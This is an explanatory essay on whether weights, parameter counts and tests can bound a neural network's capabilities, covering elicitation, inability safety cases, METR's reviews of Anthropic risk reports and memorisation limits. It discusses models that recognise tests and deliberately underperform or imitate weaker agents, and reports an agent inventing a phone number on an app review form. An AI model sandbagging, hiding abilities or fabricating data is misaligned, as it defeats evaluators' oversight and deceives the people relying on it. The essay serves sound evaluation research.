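# Establishing upper bounds on a neural network's capabilities by inspecting its weights

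## What would it mean to show that a network cannot do something?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. What it computes depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which change during training and stay fixed afterward. In a large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is text and the output is a score for every possible next piece of text. Developers and regulators mostly learn what such a model can do by testing it. Passing a test establishes a lower bound on the model's capabilities, meaning that it can do at least that much. An upper bound would establish that it can do no more than a given amount. Failing a test does not establish an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded if the question had been worded better. Researchers have therefore looked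 for upper bounds in the network itself. They count its parameters, study its architecture, estimate how much computing went into its training, prove theorems about it, or try to interpret its internal workings.

The interest in upper bounds comes largely from safety. Someone who is sure that a system cannot do some harmful thing doesn't first have to determine what goals the system has, for which the evidence is usually poor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough, includes, as one possible claim, that a system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. A developer that instead admits the capability and relies on restrictions must also promise that nobody will modify the system to remove them and that nobody will steal its weights.

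### What a weight file contains

Many published models come as files in the safetensors format, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face designed. According to the documentation on Docs.rs, such a file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is readable text that lists each tensor (a block of numbers) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The numbers fill the rest of the file. The file contains no executable code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page.

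An inspector can read a network's vocabulary size, parameter count and numerical precision from the header alone. In one small language model, the header lists a 49,152 by 576 tensor for the "embedding", the table that gives each token (a word or word fragment) its own row of numbers. So the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and represents each with 576 numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to get both numbers with a single line of code. Multiplying them gives 28.3 million parameters for this tensor, and adding up the parameters of all the tensors gives the size of the whole network. The header also gives the number type, which fixes the precision of the weights. A 16-bit weight, for example, can take at most 65,536 values.

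The header does not specify the architecture, which is the order of the network's operations. Developers normally supply that separately, in a configuration file and program code. The weights and architecture together determine what the network computes for any input, apart from small rounding differences. But no entry in the weight file has a label such as "multiplication" or "chemistry", and the file need not include a record of the training data.

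### The form of a capability claim

"This model cannot multiply" is too loose to check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list what an evaluator has to pin down: the exact system (architecture, parameters, version, whether anyone has trained it further), its settings, its tools, its token budget, the inputs and the metric. With these in hand the claim takes a simple form. Let M be the model, X a task made up of problems q, m a score for each answer, τ the threshold for success, P the set of allowed ways p of putting a problem to the model, and B the computing budget. Averaging the score over the problems gives:

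- M can do X if the average of m(M; q, p, B) is at least τ for some p in P.
- M cannot do X if the average of m(M; q, p, B) is below τ for every p in P.

One successful prompt is enough to show that a network can do something, but showing that it cannot means ruling out success on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 10^469 prompts of 100 tokens. Trying to find the prompt that brings out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

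*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average performance over prompts as well as problems, rather than by performance on the best prompt, and requires the result to be robust to small changes of wording. This definition suits a developer who wants to know what ordinary users will experience. It is too lenient for an upper bound, because a model that fails on 999 out of 1,000 wordings would count as incapable even though anyone who found the remaining wording could use the capability.

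The threshold needs similar care. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs, one close to zero for tasks that are practically impossible and a higher one for tasks that the model solves reliably. Many tasks fall between the two, so showing that a model does not do a task reliably gives much weaker assurance than showing that it cannot do it. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and the user can recognise a success, as with a program that either runs or does not. Then 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

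### Three strengths of "cannot"

A limit is more useful the more the set P and the budget B allow. The narrowest claim covers what the weights can do in a single pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers and yields one token in a language model. A wider claim also lets the model write intermediate text and read it back before answering (a chain of thought), and use tools such as a calculator. The widest also allows fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model, usually with far less data and computing than the original training. Each claim covers the narrower ones, so a limit that holds under fine-tuning also holds in a single pass, but the reverse doesn't follow.

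Where the model ends and its surroundings begin is partly a matter of convention. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes two natural boundaries. One encloses only the weights, so a prompt or a tool's result is just another input, while the other encloses the deployed system, so adding a tool creates a different system. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a new object on either view. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) also distinguishes more reasoning, which realises more of what the system could already support, from tools and retrieved documents, which can extend what it could support. A claim about "the model" that doesn't specify these choices may be true on one reading and false on another.

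### An example: multiplying two 20-digit numbers

Suppose the task is to multiply two random 20-digit numbers exactly, and success means solving at least 90% of problems. The school method requires 400 products of single digits. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, numbered from the right starting at zero, then column k of the calculation has the sum s_k of all products a_i·b_j with i + j = k. The answer's digit c_k is the remainder when s_k + r_{k−1} is divided by 10, where r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column. The twentieth digit from the right therefore depends on 210 of the 400 products, some of them only through a long chain of carries.

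A single pass yields one token, so strictly it could only answer a question like "what is the twentieth digit?" Experimenters usually let a model write the whole product without any working, so later passes can use the digits already written. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, did this with four-digit numbers and a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture that most language models use. After ordinary training, it got fewer than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. They then trained the two-layer architecture on problems with worked steps and removed the steps a few at a time. The resulting network wrote the products directly and got 100% right. The two small networks have the same layers and differ only in the values of their weights, so an inspector could not tell from the shapes alone which one can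 multiply.

Transformers can also learn to multiply longer numbers. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) extends the step-removal method to nine-digit numbers with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports a 12-layer transformer that outputs the product of two 15-digit numbers directly. Neither reaches 20 digits, but these results make it risky to assert that no transformer of moderate size could. A claim about a particular weights file would need evidence about that file.

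Running the same weights repeatedly can extend what a network can do, even if it writes no text between steps. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a network with only 321 parameters that updates each cell of a grid from its immediate neighbours. A single update cannot move a carry across the grid. After roughly one update per binary digit, the same weights multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to numbers of 4,096 bits (a 20-digit number has at most 67). Each cell starts out with the product of two input bits, so the network only has to add and carry. Still, repetition supplied the serial depth that a single update lacked, where serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must follow one another.

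A chain of thought gives a language model a similar opportunity, but also more chances to make a mistake. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that when models add, their carrying mistakes occur largely independently of one another, so a sum with n risky carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a mistake in any one of them. If the 400 digit products in our example behaved the same way, one mistake per 1,000 steps would leave only 67% of the answers correct. To meet the 90% threshold, the model could make only about one mistake per 3,800 steps.

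A calculator removes almost all of the difficulty. Bie and colleagues asked several models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits, and most were already making errors at around 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code execution than without it, because it usually wrote a short script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. Multiplication would be little harder, since the model would only need to write one line of code and copy 40 digits correctly.

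The claim is even harder to sustain if the network can be trained further. For four-digit numbers, Bai and colleagues' result refutes it, at least for anyone able to train the network their way, because the failing network's architecture can succeed with different weights. For 20-digit numbers, a claimed limit would have to state how much data and computing power the trainer may use. Without that restriction, the original weights don't matter, because enough training can overwrite all of them, and only the architecture limits what the network can do.

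### Proved, conditional and empirical limits

Limits also differ in what supports them. A proved limit follows mathematically from the weights or the architecture, with no unproven assumptions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the written working for multiplication must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which each attention head (the component that moves information between tokens) reads from exactly one position, whereas real heads blend information from many. It also gives a growth rate without a constant, so it can't be used to calculate the minimum number of steps any actual model needs to multiply 20-digit numbers.

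A conditional limit depends on a conjecture. For example, the claim that a network cannot factor 600-digit numbers with a modest amount of computation depends on the conjecture that an ordinary computer has no fast way to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody knows a fast way, and much of cryptography relies on this, but nobody has proved that none exists.

An empirical limit is a pattern in existing models, and a new method can break it. One such limit was the failure of ordinary training on four-digit products. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, reports another. In May 2025, no model solved its hardest problem, a product of two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right.

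A limit can still belong to this grade even if it was found by examining a network's internals. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that a reasoning model's internal state at the last token of a question, before it has written any reasoning, predicts whether it will answer correctly. The paper treats this as a correlate of failure under one fixed test set-up and does not infer an intrinsic limit.

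The rigor of the evidence for a limit doesn't determine how strong the limit is. A theorem about what a network can't do in a single forward pass is of little use against someone who can pair the network with a calculator, but an empirical limit that had withstood years of determined fine-tuning might be worth having.

### Why a limit needs a theory of capability

Concluding from test scores that a network cannot do something requires some view of what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that most evaluations rest on an unstated one, averaging the results and treating the remaining variation as random noise. Under that view, a score near zero means an ability near zero. Other theories from educational testing treat a problem as requiring several skills at once, so a network that lacks one skill can score poorly even if it has the others. In Bai and colleagues'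 experiment, the network that failed at multiplication had learned four of the eight digits of the answer, which its score for exact products did not show.

A network may also fail because it is doing something other than the task, such as refusing or imitating a person who is bad at arithmetic. On an account adapted from the philosophy of human ability, such failures don't by themselves count against a capability, because a model has the capability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model is "trying" in this sense if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply any inner effort. An experimenter can probe this by varying the input. For example, a model told to reply "12" to everything will answer 3 × 4 correctly, but it will give the same answer when the 4 is changed to a 5, which shows that it was not multiplying.

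On this account, training a model to refuse may change only how often it attempts a task, not whether it can do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* puts refusal training under the same heading as a lack of capability, which obscures this difference.

The conditional account has a well-known weakness, the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) sets out to explain the force of this objection. A man in a coma might well walk if he tried, yet he cannot walk, because he cannot try. Suppose, similarly, that refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever led a model to attempt a task. The model could not do the task by the formal definition above, because no allowed input reaches the threshold, but it still could by the conditional account. The formal definition is the relevant one for a company that keeps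 the weights to itself and controls every input. A company that publishes the weights has to plan for users who retrain the model, because a dormant skill makes that retraining easier.

To give an upper bound, the theory must also connect capability to something an inspector can check. Mahran's theory does this in a modest way, by holding that a model cannot perform a task that requires a distinction it does not make. If two different 20-digit numbers leave a network in exactly the same internal state, it will return the same product for both, and at least one answer will be wrong. Writing out intermediate steps would not help, nor would a calculator that received the numbers from the network. However, making the necessary distinctions does not guarantee that a model can perform the task. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes all numbers but cannot multiply them.

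## Why does a failed test not show that an ability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, and that more thorough testing of the same kind would not change this. In their view, a failed test alone is not strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

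If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts with the same prompt and settings, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, by the arithmetic in the previous section. Barnett and Thiergart accept predictions of this kind for further questions from the same set. But the result does not carry over to a better prompt, different tools or a model with more training. The testers may not have found a way to elicit the ability, or the model may not have cooperated.

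### Too little elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of poor elicitation comes from computer security. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, which is a program around the model that gives it tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when given several. In the notation of the previous section, the scaffold enlarged the set P of allowed ways to put the problem to the model, and the repeated attempts raised the budget B. The 5% correctly measured the model's performance under the original P and B, but as an estimate of the model's limit it was too low by a factor of 20.

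Testing the parts of a task separately can also miss an ability, because language models can pick up skills from instructions or examples in the prompt (in-context learning). A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore acquire the missing skills while it works. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's best performance.

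The weight of a failed test depends on how often the testers' methods would find the ability if the model had it. Suppose the testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If their methods bring out an existing ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If their methods work only half the time, it falls to 33%. So a failure can be good evidence in principle, and Barnett and Thiergart's claim is too strong if it means that no amount of effort would help. In practice nobody knows the rate, and an estimate that looks high can turn out to be wrong when someone invents a better scaffold.

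### A model that does not cooperate

The calculation above also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that can recognise a test might deliberately underperform on it, and a low score would then be weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think the danger of a hidden ability depends on who would use it. A person who wants to misuse a model has to elicit the ability, just as the testers do, and so cannot use an ability that no human can elicit. A model acting on its own does not need a human to elicit its abilities, so it might use some that the testers never found.

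Mahran's theory, mentioned in the previous section, describes more exactly what testers can learn from a model that may not cooperate. It has four steps.

**The partition of inputs.** Let s be an input and P_A(s) the percept that an agent A forms of it, which in a language model would be an internal state. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same cell for A if P_A(s) = P_A(s′), so A cannot tell them apart. A's partition is the division of all possible inputs into these cells. An agent B is at least as sharp as A if every cell of B lies inside a single cell of A. Often neither agent is at least as sharp as the other, because each makes a distinction that the other misses.

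The axiom states that an agent's behaviour depends on the input only through its percept. If E_A is the rule that turns agent A's percepts into replies, then A's reply to input s is E_A(P_A(s)), and A gives the same reply to every input in a cell. This excludes any memory of earlier questions. If a model picks its words partly at random, Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input. The axiom also applies to the evaluator, whose verdict can depend only on differences that the evaluator perceives.

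An agent that perceives more can always answer as if it perceived less. Suppose the model B is at least as sharp as its evaluator A. Then B's percept determines A's, so there is a map h with P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). If a weaker agent responds only to what A can perceive, its replies have the form E(P_A(s)). B can give the same replies by applying h and then E to its own percept, since E(h(P_B(s))) = E(P_A(s)).

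Suppose instead that B cannot tell s₁ from s₂, and that no single reply is acceptable for both. B must then get at least one of them wrong, like the network that confuses two 20-digit numbers. An evaluator who tries both inputs and can grade the replies will catch the mistake however B behaves.

### An example with four inputs

Mahran illustrates the theory with twenty worked solutions to a problem, but four are enough. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and ends in the answer 3 or 8. The evaluator looks only at the final answer, so its partition has two cells, one for each answer. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the evaluator sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the one it sent, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

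Three models take the test. The full reader perceives both the reasoning and the answer, the answer reader perceives only the answer, and the misreader perceives the reasoning but mistakes every 8 for a 3.

| Solution sent | What the judge perceives | Full reader's reply | Answer reader's reply | Misreader's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
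| valid, 8 | 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 8 | 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 |

The full reader and the answer reader give identical replies and pass every time, so the judge cannot learn that only one of them can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. The misreader fails on both solutions that end in 8. This failure reveals a real gap, but it does not show how well the misreader understands the reasoning, which it understands as well as the full reader does.

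A judge that also checks the reasoning solves only part of the problem. If the full reader gives the correct verdict on each solution, it passes all four cases and demonstrates an ability that the old judge could not have detected. But if it still replies "valid" every time, it and the answer reader both fail on the two flawed solutions, even though only the full reader has the ability.

Mahran concludes that passing a test shows that a model has at least a certain level of discrimination, but failing shows that it cannot make a distinction only if the model passes whenever it can. A safety argument that infers inability from behaviour alone therefore depends on the model cooperating. Whether a model cooperates with its testers depends on its goals, or at least its dispositions. This removes much of the appeal of upper bounds, which was that people could trust the limit without first establishing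 the system's goals.

### What the partition theory leaves open

The theory concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient, as the copying program in the previous section showed. This seriously limits how far the theory applies to language models, because a model that can repeat its prompt can already tell all prompts apart. Mahran accepts that such a model's wrong answers are mostly failures of competence, which detection from below doesn't cover. The theory explains why a failure can mislead, but it does little to help testers establish what a current model cannot do.

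Mahran's proof of emulation from above also shows only that a suitable rule for replying exists. To use that rule, a model would have to be able to compute it and know how the weaker agent behaves. Mahran does not show that any actual model can or would do this. An evaluator could detect a careless imitation, but would then learn only that the model differs from the agent it resembles, not that it is hiding anything.

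A model that imitated a weaker one exactly, on every possible input, would lack the ability under the previous section's prompt-based definition, because no prompt would bring it out. The practical danger is that the model matches the weaker one on the inputs that testers try but differs on others, or that someone later changes its weights. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, whereas Mahran's strongest results assume that the evaluator tries every input. The theory also does not estimate how many trials it would take to find a pair that the model confuses.

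Randomness also makes a passed test weaker evidence of an ability, because a model that cannot distinguish two inputs but varies its replies may get both right by luck. Let λ be the chance that its reply suits the first input. No reply suits both inputs, so the chance that it suits the second is at most 1 − λ, and the chance of passing both is at most λ(1 − λ), which never exceeds 1/4. If the pair is repeated m times, the chance of passing every round is at most 1/4^m. Five rounds bring this below one in a thousand, so ignoring randomness does little harm here.

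Both arguments concern what an observer can infer from behaviour, and Barnett and Thiergart explicitly limit their claim to such inferences. Someone who reads a model's internals does not depend on its replies in the same way, but Mahran shows that when an interpretability probe merges two internal states, this does not prove that the model merges them too.

### The case for testing anyway

Many decisions don't require a true upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided that the testers are better than any likely attacker at finding dangerous uses. Testers at a company can have advantages over outsiders because they can use a version of the model that has had no safety training and fine-tune it for the ability they are looking for, at least where they have examples to train on. If they can't get the model to show the ability,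 an outsider with an ordinary account probably can't either.

The inference depends on the testers keeping their advantage over attackers. Once a company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, attackers have nearly the same advantages as the testers. Even without the weights, a state with a large budget may be better at elicitation than the company, and its methods are likely to be secret. The testers must also think of every important route to harm, including ones that nobody has used before. Their lead has to last as long as the model is in use, and the jump from 5% to 71% on the buffer overflows happened without any change to the model.

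Another reply is to make the tests more like the work people worry about. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving an AI agent one long, realistic task, letting people help it past irrelevant obstacles, and reading the record of what it did. On an ordinary benchmark, an agent might score zero because it was stopped by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated users) or a limit on how often it could use a website. Benchmark designers also need many runs to measure average performance, so they can spend little on each. Finding the best an agent can do takes fewer runs, with a larger budget for each.

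In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some login details were. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for development, and nearly all the rest was for checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also made up a phone number for the review form, which would have gone unnoticed if only the finished app had been graded.

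Kapoor and colleagues call this eliciting an upper bound, meaning the most that an agent achieves under favourable conditions. In the sense used here, this result is still a lower bound, though a higher one than a benchmark would give. A failure under these conditions would be better evidence of inability than a benchmark failure, because the helpers have removed many other possible causes. Relying on it still means assuming that they recognised which obstacles were irrelevant and that a handful of runs is enough. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will usually fail a single run. Repeating runs soon becomes expensive, since an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. Helpers who do too much may also overstate the agent's ability by crediting it with their own work.

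### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can combine such results in a safety case, the structured safety argument mentioned in the previous section. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that a system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that divides the claim into several capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system has not crossed any of them. The sketch is an illustration, and its authors do not claim that such a case would be sound.

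*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof-of-concept template for offensive cyber capabilities. The template breaks the main claim into increasingly specific sub-claims until each one rests on evidence. It uses materials that developers already use: risk models, which describe how an attacker could turn the model's help into harm; proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity; and capability test results. Developers often leave the reasoning that connects these unstated. Stating it lets a critic dispute a particular step, which is useful even if the step turns out to be weak.

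If a model fails all the proxy tasks in such a case, a developer still needs four assumptions to conclude that it could not cause serious harm. The risk models must include every important route to harm. The proxy tasks must be no harder than the steps they represent, because a model could fail a harder proxy and still manage the real step. The testers must have come close to the model's best performance, and the model must have cooperated. Experts can examine the choice of risk models and proxies, but Barnett and Thiergart, and also Mahran, give reasons to doubt the last two assumptions.

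Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has used arguments of this kind in its published risk reports, and the nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the risk low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. But the model had passed most of the tests of its autonomy, so the tests could no longer show what it lacked, and the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Staff who have worked with a model for weeks may know a lot about its weaknesses, but they learned about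 them through their own informal elicitation, and a survey of their opinions does not remove the doubt about how good that elicitation was.

The next case concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic began its argument with the claim that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that these might be stronger than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were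 not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. The review still illustrates how much can depend on an inability claim. If the main reason to think a system safe is what it cannot do, rather than its safeguards or alignment training, then an error about its capabilities removes most of the assurance. Even without an error, the assurance weakens with each more capable model.

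METR's later work suggests that this may happen soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

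## What does the number of parameters rule out?

Multiplying a network's parameter count by its precision, both available from the file's header, gives the size of the weights in bits. The network cannot store more information than that. This limit is proven, so it holds even if the network performs below its ability in tests. However, it applies only to the total amount of information, and only to information that no rule can generate. It therefore constrains a network's knowledge far more than its abilities.

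### The counting argument

Suppose a network has P parameters of b bits each, so there are 2^(Pb) ways to set its weights. Someone then draws F facts at random, such as passwords for F people. Each fact is equally likely to take any of 2^k values, so it carries k bits of information, and there are 2^(Fk) possible lists of facts.

If the network always gives its most likely answer, each setting of the weights in a given architecture produces one set of answers, so that setting can be entirely right about only one list. An architecture that can learn every possible list therefore needs at least as many settings as there are lists, so 2^(Pb) ≥ 2^(Fk), or Fk ≤ Pb.

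A random list that exceeds this limit will almost certainly not fit. Any one setting matches a random list with probability 2^(−Fk), so the chance that at least one of the 2^(Pb) settings matches it is at most 2^(Pb−Fk). If the list exceeds the limit by 100 bits, that chance is below one in 10^30.

Networks often store only part of a list, or spread probability over several possible answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, prove a version of the limit that covers these cases by measuring how much the network's predictions reduce the uncertainty about each answer.

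A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits of weights, or 14 gigabytes. In the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li use for their experiments, a person's birth date, birthplace, university and other details carry 47.6 bits in total. The network could therefore hold at most about 2.4 billion such biographies, even without the names.

The limit holds for any prompt that does not supply the facts. It also holds when the network reasons in writing, because the network produces each word of that reasoning from its weights and the text so far. Further training can replace some facts with others, but it cannot raise the limit unless the trainer adds parameters or precision. The limit does not cover facts supplied by retrieved documents or other tools.

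A limit on the total does not rule out any particular fact. A hundred pages of text take up about 2.4 million bits even without compression, or 0.002% of the 112 billion. An inspector could conclude that the network has not memorised 20 gigabytes of random encryption keys, but could not rule out that it has memorised a particular hundred-page manual.

The number of parameters would not give even this bound without a limit on their precision. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a network can memorise N examples with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million random yes-or-no answers, that is roughly 1,000 parameters. But those answers contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that such high precision is necessary, so a network with ordinary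 16-bit weights could not memorise the answers with so few parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) reaches the same square-root rate for transformers, and also measures a network's size by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits in each.

### Facts that follow a rule

The argument holds only if the facts are random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no such limit exists for a fixed set of facts, because a designer could build them into the architecture and use no trainable parameters.

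A more common way around the limit is to replace a long table with a short rule. A table of all products of two 20-digit numbers would have about 10^40 entries of 133 bits each, which no computer could store. Yet Wei's network from the first section multiplied much longer numbers with 321 parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "What is 2^100?" and may have either memorised the 31 digits or calculated them.

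There is no general way to check whether a rule generates a set of facts, because the length of a string's shortest description is uncomputable. The limit is therefore easiest to apply to randomly generated data, such as keys and passwords. Most real facts are partly predictable. For example, a university's founding year needs about 9 bits if it is likely to fall between 1500 and 2025, and fewer if the university's name or country narrows it down.

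### How much trained networks store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how close training comes to the limit. They trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. They drew the details at random, so the networks could not infer them, and showed each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. The best networks stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 repetitions, the figure fell to about 1 bit. When each useful fact appeared 100 times but seven-eighths of the text was junk, the networks stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk.

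Morris and colleagues trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A network that has memorised part of a sequence predicts it better than chance, so the sequence can be written in fewer bits. The reduction measures how much the network has memorised. As they added more sequences, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the number of bits in each weight but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

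Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer transformers to memorise random answers to short equations and found a much lower figure of about 0.8 bits per parameter. They also trained the same kind of network on correct answers to modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime p. For p = 113, the training set had 6,328 equations. Random answers to that many equations would carry about 43,000 bits, so a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

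The smallest networks that mastered real division had slightly fewer parameters than this, and they also solved equations that Song and Ye left out of the training set. The counting limit still holds, because 55,000 16-bit parameters can store about 20 times as much. But the result shows that a capacity measured on random data can be too low for data that follows a rule.

### Does better training beat the limit?

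In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) tuned their training much more thoroughly, trying 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. Their facts linked a subject and a relation to a random object, in the form (Paris, capital of, France). For each list of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall all of it, showing each fact up to 40,000 times.

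The necessary width d, the number of values representing each token, rose only from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts. The best fit for N facts was d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09. Such a network has 12d² + 15d parameters outside the embedding table, so that count grew roughly as the square of log N, whereas earlier experiments had suggested growth in proportion to N.

This appears to break the counting limit. Each object in the longest list was one of 16,640 entities and so carried 14 bits, which makes about 700,000 bits in total. A network of width 19 has only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, so each would have to hold 152 bits, when a parameter normally has 16 or 32.

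The explanation is the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity and relation its own token, so the table had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters. When those are counted too, the network stored 2.18 bits per parameter, well within the limit. For the six longest lists, the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 because the table grew with the list.

Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while shrinking the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192. Because the smaller table had less room, the rest of the network had to grow, and the necessary width rose from 6 to 45. By the same arithmetic, the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and about 1.8 with the small one.

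Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. Counting all parameters, they find 2.18 bits per parameter, which gives little support for this because it is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure and below that of Morris and colleagues. Their experiment is better evidence that measured capacity depends on training. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew roughly as N^1.5. With full tuning, far smaller networks of the same architecture held the same lists.

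A measured capacity is therefore only a lower bound on what would fit. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this about their own figure, because training may not find the best setting of the weights. For a network of 7 billion parameters, the proved limit and the measured figures lead to very different totals:

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting argument, 16-bit weights | 16 | 112 billion bits (14 GB) |
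| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.2 GB) |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.2 | 15 billion bits (1.9 GB) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.8 GB) |
| Song and Ye | 0.8 | 5.5 billion bits (0.7 GB) |

All the measured figures come from networks of at most 500 million parameters, so applying them to a larger network is an extrapolation. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. An inspector who treated 14 billion bits as the maximum could be wrong by a factor of eight.

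Compressing a network's weights can tighten the upper bound on how much it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained networks to 8 bits and found almost no loss of knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. If a 7-billion-parameter network still recalls a set of random facts after an inspector rounds its weights to 8 bits, those facts must fit into 56 billion bits. This bound does not cover any facts the network lost in the rounding.

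### Total and active parameters

Some large models are mixture-of-experts networks, which divide parts of their layers into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, are far fewer than the total. The counting limit depends on the total, because different questions can draw on different experts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less information than ordinary networks with the same total.

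### A limit on features

A counting argument also applies to functions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that if an architecture can compute any function in a class of C functions, given suitable weights, then almost every function in the class needs at least log₂ C bits of weights.

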